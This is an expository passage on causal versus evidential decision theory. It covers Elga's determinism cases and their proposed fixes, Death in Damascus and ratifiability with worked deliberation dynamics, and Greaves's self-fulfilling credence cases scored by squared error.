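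Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, uses two cases to show that no single policy works in every case. In both, you choose whether to raise your hand. Let D be the proposition that a particular deterministic theory states the laws of nature, and suppose your evidence makes D more likely than not. In the first case, you raise your hand to endorse D and keep it down to deny D, and you care only about speaking the truth. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand.

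In the second case, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. You very much want H to be true, but you slightly prefer not to raise your hand. You cannot influence the state of the world in 1900, so a causal theorist will say you should keep your hand down, just as she would take both boxes.

Both causal and evidential theorists usually value an option by its expected value on the supposition that you take it. They disagree about how to do the supposing. Elga proves that no way of doing it yields both verdicts. If you suppose that you raise your hand, let a be the probability that H and D are both true, and b the probability that H is true and D is false. If you suppose that you keep it down, let d be the probability that H is true and D is false, and f the probability that both are false. (H and D can't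 both be true if you keep your hand down, and D can't be true without H if you raise it.)

The verdict about the laws requires a > d + f, since a is your probability of speaking the truth if you raise your hand and d + f is your probability of doing so if you don't. The verdict about 1900 is supposed to hold however slight your preference for keeping your hand down. It therefore requires that H be at least as probable if you keep it down, which means d ≥ a + b. Putting these together:

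a > d + f ≥ d ≥ a + b ≥ a

So a would have to be greater than itself.

Elga also argues that if D is more likely than not, D and H cannot both keep their probabilities whichever option you suppose. Suppose they did. If you raise your hand, D can be true only if H is, so D is no more probable than H. If you keep it down, D can be true only if H is false, so D is no more probable than not-H. D's probability would then be at most one half, which contradicts the assumption that D is more likely than not.

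Elga lists responses to the problem and finds a difficulty with each. You could say that your choice influences the laws, or that it influences the past. You could deny that one of the cases is a genuine decision. You could also vary what you hold fixed when supposing a choice, keeping the laws fixed for bets on the laws and the past fixed for bets on the past. But you would then need to say what to hold fixed in a decision that involves both.

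Many of the proposed repairs concern the word "would". As McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the standard theory implies that, under deterministic laws, if anything in the present had been different, either the laws would have been broken or the distant past would have been different. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks Cian Dorr has made a strong case that the past would have been different. On that view, P would be false if Suzie raised her hand, and a formula that uses such conditionals recommends Bet 2.

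Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* shows that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. The new proposition is that the laws and the state the world was actually in yesterday at noon together necessitate that the agent keeps her arm down. Its truth depends on the laws and on that state, and the description picks out the same state whatever she does. If we follow Dorr and hold the laws fixed, the proposition therefore has the same truth value whether or not she raises her arm. The formula then recommends raising it for the chance of $10, and she is again sure to lose a dollar.

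Others try to keep both the past and the laws. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes an account of conditionals on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if you had chosen differently. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the standard account of conditionals rather than causal decision theory itself. One of their remedies allows impossible worlds into the account. Functional decision theorists ran into a similar difficulty when they asked what would follow if a mathematical function returned something it doesn't. It seems that anyone who varies an act while holding fixed everything that determines it must suppose something impossible.

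### Credences that depend on the prizes

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) accepts Elga's algebra but rejects the proof's assumption that the agent has the same credences in both cases. An agent who learns what the prizes are may become more confident that she will act in a particular way. If her act is a sign of something in the past, her credences about the past should change as well.

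In Fusco's example, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor called Dolly has left you $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. She has left nothing in the other town. From long habit, you are 75% confident that you will stay and that she predicted it. Staying has a causal value of 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going has a causal value of 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. You therefore lean towards staying, which makes you more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and you end up certain that you will stay.

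Suppose instead that Dolly isn't involved. A richer predictor put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and there is $5 waiting in Secaucus if you go. This is a Newcomb problem. Going is $5 better whatever she predicted, so you lean towards going, and end up certain that you will go and that she predicted it. You started with the same credences in both problems but finished with different ones. Fusco concludes that even if no single set of final credences could justify both of Elga's verdicts, an agent might reach both from the same initial credences.

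If you face both predictors at once, you have a single new problem. Staying pays $30 if they predicted that you would stay and nothing otherwise, while going pays $25 if they predicted that you would stay and $20 otherwise. Neither option dominates, so causal theory is not already committed to either. With your starting credences, staying has an expected value of $22.50 and going $23.75.

Fusco is right that a causal theorist's credences can depend on the prizes. But the New Jersey story doesn't fully reproduce the difficulty, because your starting credences already favour staying in New Jersey in the first problem and going in the second. Elga's further argument also needs only one set of credences in one problem. As long as those credences make D more likely than not, you can't hold both D and H fixed unless you are willing to suppose that D is true, H is false and you raise your hand anyway.

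### When something already settles the act

Kment thinks causal and evidential theorists are each right about some cases. In Kment's view, a deliberating agent should hold fixed the facts that her decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws of nature, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all of those facts.

If the past and the laws settle what Suzie does, and raising her hand is compatible with them, then they settle that she raises it. So P is false and raising her hand is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, lowering it is worth $1. But if the unaffected facts leave both options open, assuming that an option is compatible with them tells her nothing new, and she reasons as a causal theorist would. An agent should use the evidential formula on the assumption that unaffected facts determine her act, and the causal formula on the assumption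 that they don't. If she is unsure which is true, she should take a weighted average of the two.

It follows that determinists should sometimes take only one box, and Kment accepts that he has to restrict the dominance principle. Some causal theorists may find this unacceptable. With the usual payoffs, the evidential formula favours one box by $979,000, while the causal formula favours two boxes by only $1,000. So an agent's slight suspicion that the past settles her choice should be enough to change what she does.

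Kment also has to be careful about which facts count as unaffected by a decision. In a deterministic world, the laws together with yesterday's state of the universe are true in exactly the same possible worlds as the laws together with tomorrow's state. But what you do now may affect tomorrow's state and doesn't affect yesterday's. Your decision can therefore affect only one of two propositions that are true in all the same worlds. This blocks the quick argument that anyone who influences tomorrow must also influence yesterday.

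The causal reading has trouble with forward influence too. Suppose a government department will improve the world in the morning if you press a button before eight o'clock. If you don't press yours, Mary will press hers soon afterwards, with the same result. Pressing your button would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press it, because the world will improve anyway. For Kment, what matters is how good the outcome is given the unaffected facts, and causing a good outcome has no importance of its own.

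Kment takes no position on whether an agent can be free, or control her act, if the past determines it. One can therefore accept his advice to take Bet 2 but reject the guarantee thesis and deny that Suzie controls P, or even her own hand.

### News about one's own choice

Some philosophers think causal theory has special difficulty with foreknowledge, which is knowledge caused by the future events it is about. Satan's crystal ball, which Price used to defend taking one box, provides evidence of this kind. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that such cases raise no new problems for causal theory, and seem to only because people confuse two kinds of control.

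Gallow introduces the distinction with a case that involves only a prediction. You may take the left box or the right box. If a predictor predicted that you would take the left box, both boxes contain $100. If he predicted that you would take the right box, both contain $10. You are certain that he was correct. The left box therefore has an evidential value of $100 and the right box has one of $10, but on causal theory the boxes have equal value because they always contain the same amount.

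As you lean towards the left box, you should become more confident that each box contains $100. Gallow says that you control what it is rational for you to believe about the money, but not how much money there is. The difference shows up if you watch a friend make the choice when you can see inside both boxes. If she is an evidential theorist, she would pay up to $90 for the left box. The other box contains the same amount, so to you the payment looks like a waste.

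The same test is less convincing in Suzie's case. A friend who could see that P was true would notice that Bet 1 then pays more than Bet 2. But if the friend is also a determinist, she knows that Suzie will take Bet 2. She could recommend Bet 1 only by imagining that Suzie does something the past and the laws rule out. A determinist friend watching someone choose between the boxes might also know what that person will choose, but she can at least point to money in the other box.

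In Gallow's example of foreknowledge, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains this year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift, and your choice makes no difference to who opens which. An oracle who perceives the future tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy. Should you put the sticker on your own gift?

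If the oracle can't be wrong, putting the sticker on your own gift guarantees that Santa gave you the toy, and putting it on your sister's guarantees that he gave it to her. The guarantee thesis therefore implies that you control what Santa did, even if determinism is false. Gallow reports that another philosopher, Roberts, draws a similar conclusion, arguing that putting the sticker on your own gift must cause Santa to have given you the toy because it is a rational way to get the toy. Gallow assumes that it doesn't cause this. We should work out what would have happened if you had chosen differently by imagining a choice that doesn't depend on its own causal past, including what the oracle said. Suppose your gift contains the toy. If you had put the sticker on your sister's gift instead, the sticker would have been on the coal.

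This causal answer is clear, but it implies that the oracle is wrong in the imagined case, just as Lewis's answer implies that the laws are broken in Suzie's. Someone who trusts the oracle completely may feel that Gallow is telling her to ignore the most useful thing she knows.

### Atlantis and the fly

Another approach keeps the laws and allows an agent's act to influence the past through ordinary physics. *Backward Causation* (Stradis, 2022) examines a theory of this kind by the philosopher of physics David Albert. On Albert's theory, one event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. To find out what would have happened without the first event, we take the present state of the universe, change it as little as possible so that the event doesn't occur, and run the laws forwards and backwards from there. This method requires no miracle, but the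 resulting past may differ from the actual one.

What you do now usually makes no difference to the past, because the present is full of records of it, such as memories, photographs and ruins. If you had snapped your fingers a moment ago, nearly all of these records would still exist and would still be evidence of the same past. There are no comparable records of the future, so snapping your fingers can easily make a difference to it.

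However, if an event has left no records, nothing in the present holds it fixed when we suppose that you acted differently. Suppose that Atlantis existed and has left no trace, and that you have just kept your fingers still. If you had snapped them, the present would still contain no trace of Atlantis, and most histories leading to such a present don't include the city. So, on this theory, keeping your fingers still probably caused Atlantis to exist. Albert replies that nobody could observe such a thing, because the lack of records that makes the influence possible also gives us every reason to think there was no Atlantis.

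Stradis points out that countless small events seem to have left no records. If a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty and left no record, Albert's account would count whatever you are doing now among the causes of the splash. Stradis defends Albert by arguing that records disperse instead of disappearing. The splash makes a wave, the wave startles a dragonfly, and a frog eats the dragonfly. A well-fed frog is very poor evidence of a splash, but the traces multiply as they become less reliable, and together they make the splash probable. Stradis admits that he has not proved that every event leaves several traces. For example, a speck of dust that fell on Mars long ago might not have left several.

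He then considers the charge that Albert's theory lets us control the past. He says that control requires something in addition to causation, since we cause many things we don't control, such as a win at roulette. Mathias Frisch suggests that the additional requirement is knowledge of the consequences. In Frisch's example, a pianist is playing a piece that repeats a melody once, with a different ending each time. She can't remember whether she has played the melody once or twice, but she knows that she always plays the piece correctly. If she plays the first ending, she has played the melody once, and if she plays the second, she has played it twice. She therefore seems to control how many times she has already played it. Albert objects that this isn't control, because she can't profit from it.

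Alison Fernandes describes a case in which an agent can control a past outcome. A scientist will pay you if a fly flew past your face a moment ago, which he will check on a screen. You are an expert swatter, and you swat only when a fly has just gone by. If your swat and the screen are the only records of the fly, swatting seems to make it the case that the fly was there, and you get paid.

Stradis replies that there are always other records, including your brain state, air currents and light leaving through the window. These would show where the fly had been even if you hadn't swatted, so your swat doesn't cause the fly to have been there. If we stipulate that no other records exist, the influence is real, but you couldn't know you were in such a situation.

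This defence is reasonable for flies and melodies, but it appears to fail for Suzie's bet. However many records there are, P is false in every world that obeys our laws and in which she raises her hand. If she lowers it, she therefore meets Albert's condition for causing P to be true. As a convinced determinist, she knows this, as Frisch requires, and she makes a dollar from it, which gives her the profit that Albert and Fernandes require. Stradis could answer that P isn't an ordinary event, because it describes a microscopic arrangement that nobody would mention outside a philosophical bet. That would protect our ordinary belief that we can't control the past, but only by setting Suzie's case aside.

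### Starting from the agent

Ismael rejects the picture of causation behind the source requirement. In Newtonian physics, a complete state of the world at one time fixes the states at all earlier and later times. The laws do not imply that the past forces the future. If the past compels Suzie's act because it entails the act, then her act helps to compel the past, because it is part of a complete present state that entails the past.

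Causal claims add to the laws by describing what would happen if we intervened on a variable, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their graphs. Smoking causes both cancer and bad breath, so the two are correlated, but giving people mints would not prevent cancer. An agent deciding what to do needs this kind of information about how later events depend on her act, whatever the act itself depends on. According to Ismael, the fundamental laws neither provide this information nor conflict with it, because they don't specify what would happen if an intervention made a variable independent of its past.

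This is a good reason to doubt the source requirement, but it doesn't help Suzie choose a bet. If we set her hand's movement ourselves, independently of the past, P stays as it was and Bet 1 looks better again.

In later work, Ismael asks why the future seems open to us when the past seems fixed. She answers that we feel able to make a difference to the future but not to the past. She calls this feeling the practical arrow, and explains it by pointing out that an agent is part of the world she is trying to predict. An agent who walks across a beach, for example, leaves footprints, and she can choose where to walk with the footprints in mind.

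In *The practical arrow*, Price thinks this explains why we can affect the future but not why we can't affect the past. He imagines a mind that observes its own body as if it were a stranger's, predicting what the body will do without deciding anything. Its predictions might even disturb the body's behaviour. Such a mind would know that it was part of the world, but it would have no sense of controlling the future. Price concludes that we also have to appeal to how agents are oriented in time.

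He draws on Frank Ramsey's view that what I am about to do can be a sign of the past for other people, but not for me as I decide. An observer might infer from a woman's choice of doughnut that she grew up in Berlin, but it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up there. Ramsey's view fits most decisions but not Suzie's, because she is certain that her choice will reveal something about the past that she can't find out any other way.

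Taylor goes further than Ismael and treats the ability to act as basic. She starts with an agent who makes observations and takes actions, and asks which hypotheses the agent could test, rather than starting with physics and looking for a place in it for choice. "If I strike the match, it will light" is a causal hypothesis because, if it is false, an agent who can strike the match can show that it is. Physical laws are hypotheses of the same kind that cover more cases.

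For such an agent, "I will take action A" can't be a law, since she can refute it by doing something else. The same is true of "I will do whatever this program outputs", if she can run the program first. A determinist can reply that this argument refutes only versions of determinism in which the agent knows the predictions in advance.

Taylor therefore considers an agent who believes that she herself runs on a certain computer. She might try to refute this by finding out what the computer will do next and then doing the opposite. If she simulated the computer herself, she would already have acted by the time she had simulated its next action. A faster computer could run the simulation and show her the result, but her action may depend on what it shows her, so it can't compute her action before its own output is settled. Taylor concludes that if free choice and determinism are compatible,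 this is because of limits on what the agent can know. Whether an act is open then depends on the agent's uncertainty, not on how the world is apart from any point of view.

On this account, the source requirement gets things in the wrong order, because the physics that supposedly settles the act is a set of hypotheses about what an agent would observe if she acted in various ways. Taylor does not discuss Ahmed's bet, but the account fairly clearly implies that Suzie can test either "If I take Bet 2, I will win a dollar" or "If I take Bet 1, I will lose a dollar" by acting, and she is certain of both. She can't test whether Bet 1 would have paid $10 on an occasion when she took Bet 2.

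## Death in Damascus: unstable choices

In Newcomb's problem and in Suzie's bet, the causal theorist doesn't need to know what she is likely to do, because one option is better by the same amount whatever her credences are. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case in which the better option depends on how likely she thinks she is to choose each one. They adapted it from an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he will come for the man tomorrow. The terrified man rides to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

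Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book whose entries are based on highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the story to at least the ninth century and cites Reed Richter for a version in which travelling itself has disutility.

### The fare to Aleppo

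Suppose a woman in the same position values survival at 1 and death at 0. Travelling to Aleppo subtracts 0.1 from either value, and Death's prediction is 90% accurate whichever city she chooses.

| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The evidential formula gives a clear answer:

V(stay) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

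V(go) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0

She will probably die in either city, so she may as well save the fare. If travel were free, both options would be worth 0.1 and the evidential theorist would be indifferent.

For the causal formula, we need her unconditional credence about where Death is waiting, and this depends on what she expects to do. Let x be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death is waiting in Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x, and her credence that he is waiting in Damascus is 0.9 − 0.8x. If she stays, she survives if Death is in Aleppo. If she goes, she survives if he is in Damascus, but she pays the fare either way. So:

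U(stay) = 0.1 + 0.8x

U(go) = (0.9 − 0.8x) − 0.1 = 0.8 − 0.8x

The two values are equal when 1.6x = 0.7, or x = 0.4375. Going is better when x is lower, and staying is better when x is higher. Each option therefore looks better only while she thinks she is sufficiently unlikely to choose it.

In Death in Damascus, the evidential reading gives the agent less control than the causal reading does, whereas in Newcomb's problem it gives her more. Her probability of surviving is 0.1 whichever city she chooses, so on the evidential reading she controls only whether she pays the fare. On the causal reading she controls whether she lives, because wherever Death is waiting, one of her options would save her. But she can't tell which one, and leaning towards either is evidence that it is the wrong one.

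### Acts that survive being chosen

Richard Jeffrey introduced a test for such choices, called ratifiability, which Skyrms describes as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. Roughly, an act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent expects to do it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, defines a causal version, in which an act is ratifiable if it has the highest causal value supposing the agent has irrevocably decided on it.

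Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test, since it is still $1,000 better after the agent has decided on it. Neither option passes in Death in Damascus. If the woman is sure that she will go (x = 1), going is worth 0 and staying is worth 0.9. If she is sure that she will stay (x = 0), going is worth 0.8 and staying is worth 0.1.

Joyce rejects the principle that a rational agent never chooses an act she knows she will regret choosing, because in a case like Death in Damascus it would forbid everything she can do. A weaker principle forbids a regrettable act only if she has an alternative that she would not regret. In Damascus she has no such alternative, so the weaker principle forbids nothing and doesn't help her choose.

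In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) takes foreseeable regret more seriously and uses it against both standard theories. He imagines a Newcomb chooser who types her choice into a computer and sees what the boxes contain before anyone carries out her instruction. An evidential theorist types "one box", even though she knows from the dominance argument that she will wish she had typed "both", whatever she then sees. A causal theorist avoids this regret in Newcomb's problem but can't avoid regret where no act is ratifiable. Arntzenius concludes that causal theory needs an account of what a rational agent believes about her own choice.

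### Deliberating from even odds

Skyrms's model of deliberation offers one. The woman's state of indecision at any moment is the set of probabilities she assigns to her acts. The value of the status quo is the average of her options' values, weighted by those probabilities. A rule for revising the probabilities "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only when that act is worth more than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such acts. After each revision, she updates her credence about where Death is and recalculates these values.

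One such rule multiplies each act's probability by its value and divides by the value of the status quo. Suppose she starts out thinking the two acts equally likely. Going is then worth 0.4 and staying 0.5, so the status quo is worth 0.45. Her new credence that she will go is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.45, or about 0.444. She now thinks Death is a little less likely to be in Aleppo, so staying has become slightly worse and going slightly better.

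| Revisions | Credence in going | Value of going | Value of staying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.4000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.4444 | 0.4444 | 0.4556 |
| 2 | 0.4384 | 0.4493 | 0.4507 |
| 3 | 0.4376 | 0.4499 | 0.4501 |

Her credence approaches 0.4375, where both options are worth 0.45 and the rule makes no further change. If she had started with a credence of 0.1 in going, it would have risen to about 0.31 after one revision and then towards 0.4375. Other rules, such as the one in the online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics*, take different steps but have the same resting point.

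The revisions must be gradual. If at every step she became certain that she would do whatever currently looked better, she would swing between being sure of staying and being sure of going, and never settle. Armendt notes that a process with separate steps can oscillate, but will converge if the revisions shrink suitably. A continuous process that seeks the good goes straight to the resting point.

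At the resting point, the causal formula gives each option a value of 0.45, but she expects to get only about 0.06. She thinks there is a 90% chance that Death is waiting in whichever city she ends up in, so she expects 0.1 from the chance of survival, less an average fare of 0.04375. The causal formula gives 0.45 because it ignores the evidence that each option provides about where Death is. The case of the exact copies had a similar mismatch. Deliberation has made her causal values stable, but an evidential theorist will say that they are still the wrong values.

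Deliberation can unsettle the evidential theorist's choice too. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) applies Huttegger's model, in which self-knowledge gradually removes the correlation between act and prediction. How this happens doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, but it does in Death in Damascus. Suppose that by the end her credence that Death is in Aleppo is q, whatever she does. Staying is then worth q and going is worth 0.9 − q by either formula, so she should go if q is below 0.45 and stay if it is above. If her two conditional credences started at 0.9 and 0.1 and met at 0.5, she would stay. If they met at 0.4, she would go. Khan concludes that reconciling causal and evidential decision theory here requires questionable assumptions.

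### Egan's shooter

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that cases like this are counterexamples to causal theory. In one, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She would be glad to kill him, but things would go very badly for her if she shot and missed. She is a good shot, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim. At first, she thinks she probably won't shoot and therefore probably doesn't have the lesion, so causal theory ranks shooting above refraining. Egan and the people he asked thought shooting would plainly be irrational, since by the time she had decided to shoot, she would expect to miss.

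Joyce assumes that 30% of the people in Mary's position have the lesion. Of those who have it, 70% shoot and all of them miss, while 10% of those without it shoot and all of them hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. Mary's initial credence that she will shoot is 0.28, and shooting has a causal value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If she were certain that she would shoot, her credence in the lesion would be 0.75, and shooting would be worth −5. If she were certain that she would refrain, that credence would be 0.125 and shooting would be worth 7.5, so neither option is ratifiable.

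Joyce replies that Egan has misread causal theory, which requires Mary to evaluate her options by her current credences but doesn't require her to act on every evaluation she makes along the way. She should act on an evaluation only if it is based on all the relevant evidence available to her and is compatible with her being confident that she will do what is best. Her first evaluation meets neither condition. It favours shooting only because she thinks she is unlikely to shoot, and she has not yet taken into account that her preference for shooting is evidence that she has the lesion. Once she has, her credence that she has the lesion settles at 0.5, where shooting and refraining are both worth 0.

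Joyce then says that she may either shoot, which Egan's informants denied, or refrain. He adds that she will end up leaning towards refraining, which helps explain their intuition. However, which way she leans depends on how she revises her beliefs. If she keeps her credences in the lesion conditional on each act fixed, she settles at 0.6 for shooting, which makes her credence in the lesion 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. If she instead keeps fixed the rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot, she settles at 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 for shooting. Joyce prefers the second method, which treats her as one more member of the population whose behaviour the lesion influences, but he admits that he has no principled argument against the first.

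The choice of which credences to hold fixed also arises in Damascus, where it makes less difference. The figure of 0.4375 depends on the woman holding fixed her credences about Death's location given each act. If she started at even odds and instead held fixed her credences about her act given Death's location, she would settle at 0.46.

Armendt has a simpler reply to Egan. According to causal theory, Mary should shoot given her first credences and refrain given her second, and each recommendation is correct at the time. Egan's intuition comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. If Mary took another step, she would notice that her new preference for refraining was evidence that she didn't have the lesion, and shooting would look better again.

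Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Egan's cases compelling and proposes a new theory that stays as close as possible to causal theory. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions rather than outward acts like shooting. On this view, the verdict depends on what counts as an option.

### What a rational agent may expect of herself

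Arntzenius requires the agent to reach the resting point. In another of Egan's examples, Johnny can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, so pressing has a causal value of 8.9. But he thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to press the button. His credence that he is one is 0.9 conditional on pressing and 0 conditional on not pressing. If he became sure that he would press, the causal value of pressing would fall to −89.

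Deliberation settles when pressing is also worth 0, which happens when Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11. Since that credence is 0.9 times his credence that he will press, his credence that he will press must be 10/99, or about 0.1. (The figures that Arntzenius prints, 9/110 and 10/110, don't make the two options equal.) On Arntzenius's theory, Johnny will have these credences if he is rational. An ideally rational agent need not go through the steps, since she would never have had the wrong credences. The model of deliberation only helps us see that there is a resting point. Arntzenius shows that there is always a resting point if the agent has finitely many acts and states to consider and her rule for revising her credences is continuous. If there are several, he adds, an ideally rational agent will be at a resting point with the highest utility.

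Causal theory, developed in this way, restricts what an agent may believe about her own act. If the woman in Damascus were sure that she would go, she would have a reason to stay, and so a reason to stop being sure. The same would happen in reverse if she were sure that she would stay. Only a credence of 0.4375 gives her no reason to revise it. Causal theory was meant to consider only what her acts cause, but this version also requires her credence about those acts to be consistent with how she would react to having it.

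This brings the causal theorist close to the self-consistent-belief reading of control, but the two still differ. The woman doesn't choose her credence, and there is no other stable credence for her to choose. (Which credence would serve her best, if she could pick one, is a separate question.) A stable credence also doesn't have to be accurate. Hers would be accurate only if people who had reached her state of mind went to Aleppo in about 44% of cases, and the calculation doesn't ensure that they do.

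Armendt rejects the requirement entirely. He thinks an agent may act on her current values whenever her deliberation ends, whether she has reached a resting point, run out of time or got tired. If the woman has to leave the moment she reaches even odds, she should stay in Damascus, since staying is then worth 0.5 and going 0.4. He grants that she would reach the resting point if she kept deliberating and it took no time or effort. But thinking usually takes both, and the exact figure is hard to find in any case less tidy than this one. Someone who recognises the pattern can skip the deliberation and just pick, because she knows the options would end up tied.

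Joyce could accept this for people with limited time. The disagreement matters more for an ideal agent with free access to her own states of mind. If she knows that her preference is evidence about where Death is, it is hard to see how she could rationally ignore it, whatever decision rule she follows. I think the requirement is well supported for such an agent, but it comes from the demand that she use all her evidence, not from the causal formula alone.

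### From a credence to an act

The woman still has to be in one city or the other tomorrow, but at a credence of 0.4375 her two options are tied, so the calculation doesn't determine whether she goes to Aleppo.

Arntzenius answers that a "mixed decision" is just having certain credences about one's acts at the end of a rational deliberation. Decision theory then evaluates those credences and doesn't determine which acts are rational. He calls this view "odd, to say the least", but adopts it because he finds the alternatives worse. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of Egan's cases the proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account. Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, presents a stronger claim: if we ignore the time and effort of thinking, an agent cannot decide on an act that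 is not an equilibrium of her deliberation. By that standard, the woman can't decide to go or to stay, even though she will do one of them.

On Joyce's account, she picks one of the two cities, and either choice is rational because neither is worse than the other by her final credences. Her act probabilities at the resting point measure how strongly she is motivated towards each option, and she needn't treat them simply as forecasts of what she will do. She may think that people with her motives go to Aleppo 44% of the time without thinking there is a 44% chance that she will.

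But Death predicts what she will do, including how she will break the tie. Suppose she knows that she always stays at home when she can't make up her mind. At the resting point, she can then foresee that she will stay. Her credence in going drops towards 0, she infers that Death is probably in Damascus, and going looks better again. She can remain at the resting point only if she can't foresee which option she will pick. Joyce accepts that an agent may regret her choice as soon as she makes it, and doesn't think this is irrational when every option would bring the same regret. This seems right about regret, but the theory still relies on her not knowing which option she will pick, even though it requires her to use everything she knows about herself.

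If Death could not foresee how a fair coin would land, tossing one to choose her city would give her an even chance of survival wherever he was waiting. After subtracting the average fare of 0.05, the toss would be worth 0.45. Each option has the same causal value at the resting point, but being 44% confident that she will go leaves her city correlated with Death's. The coin would break that correlation, so she could expect to get the 0.45.

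However, the coin may not help, or may not be available. In Paul Weirich's version of the story, if the man randomises, Death knows and finds him wherever he is. Arntzenius points out that people rarely have a device that will choose for them and carry out the choice. If the woman had one, she would face a different problem, with an extra option for each probability she could set on the device.

Joyce denies that having a coin to toss always solves the problem. If the agent expects to toss it and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, staying is worth 0.5 and tossing is worth 0.45, so she prefers to stay. Tossing is ratifiable only if her credence that Death is in Aleppo is exactly 0.45. (If travel is free and she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, tossing a fair coin is ratifiable.) She might also toss the coin, see that it has landed on the side for going,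 and refuse to pay the fare. If she can overrule the coin, she still has to choose after it lands.

The trouble is partly that "uncertain" covers two conditions. The woman is uncertain where Death is waiting because she lacks information, and more evidence would reduce this epistemic uncertainty. She is also uncertain whether she will go to Aleppo because she hasn't made up her mind, and she ends this agentive uncertainty by deciding. A friend who wonders where she will be tomorrow has only epistemic uncertainty about the same journey.

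Skyrms's model represents both conditions by probabilities and revises them together. That is reasonable as long as x is evidence about where Death is, because she can infer something about his prediction from her inclinations. It becomes misleading if she treats x like a forecast of somebody else's journey and waits to see how it turns out. More information about her inclinations can bring her to 0.4375 but no further, and she has to resolve the remaining uncertainty by choosing.

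It isn't always clear whether an agent should treat her own future conduct as something to decide or something to predict. Someone thinking of paying for a year of evening classes can resolve to attend them all, or she can estimate how many she will miss from how many she missed last year. In Damascus, deciding and predicting interfere with each other. The woman can end her uncertainty about the journey whenever she likes by making a choice, but each time she does, she gets evidence that she has chosen the wrong city.

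## Beliefs that make themselves true

The woman in Damascus can learn from her own inclinations where Death is probably waiting, but her inclinations don't cause him to be there. Sometimes, though, a person's confidence that something will happen affects whether it does. An insomniac who is sure she will lie awake may lie awake because she is sure of it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves devised two idealised cases of this kind.

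### Leap and Promotion

In Leap, Bob is about to try to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him so much that his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. For example, if his credence is 0.9, his chance is 0.9. Every credence he could have is therefore self-consistent.

In the Promotion case, Alice wants a promotion from an insecure boss who dislikes confident people. She is bad at hiding her confidence, and her chance of success is one minus her credence that she will succeed. If her credence is 0.9, her chance is 0.1. The two are equal only at 0.5, so 0.5 is the only self-consistent credence.

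A common measure of a credence's accuracy is its squared error, where lower is better. The error is the square of one minus the credence if the proposition turns out true, and the square of the credence if it turns out false. With a credence of 0.9, Bob has an expected error of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

| Credence in success | Leap: chance | Leap: expected error | Promotion: chance | Promotion: expected error |
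| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If x is the credence and c the chance, some algebra splits the expected error into two parts:

Expected error = (x − c)² + c(1 − c)

The term (x − c)² measures how far the credence is from the chance, and c(1 − c) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Someone forecasting the weather can reduce only the first term, because her credence doesn't change the chance of rain. Bob's credence always matches his chance of clearing the chasm, so he can improve his score only by making the outcome more predictable. He does best if he is certain that he will clear the chasm or certain that he will fall into it, and accuracy gives him no reason to prefer one to the other.

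For Alice, 0.5 is both the self-consistent credence and the most accurate one. A credence of 0 would be best for her career, since it guarantees the promotion, but it would also be as inaccurate as possible. With different numbers, the self-consistent credence may not be the most accurate. Suppose her boss is less hostile, so that her chance of promotion is one minus half her credence. The self-consistent credence is then 2/3, with an expected error of about 0.222. A credence of 0.625 has a slightly lower expected error, about 0.219, even though her chance of promotion would then be 0.6875. To minimise her expected error, Alice would have to hold a credence that she knew was too low.

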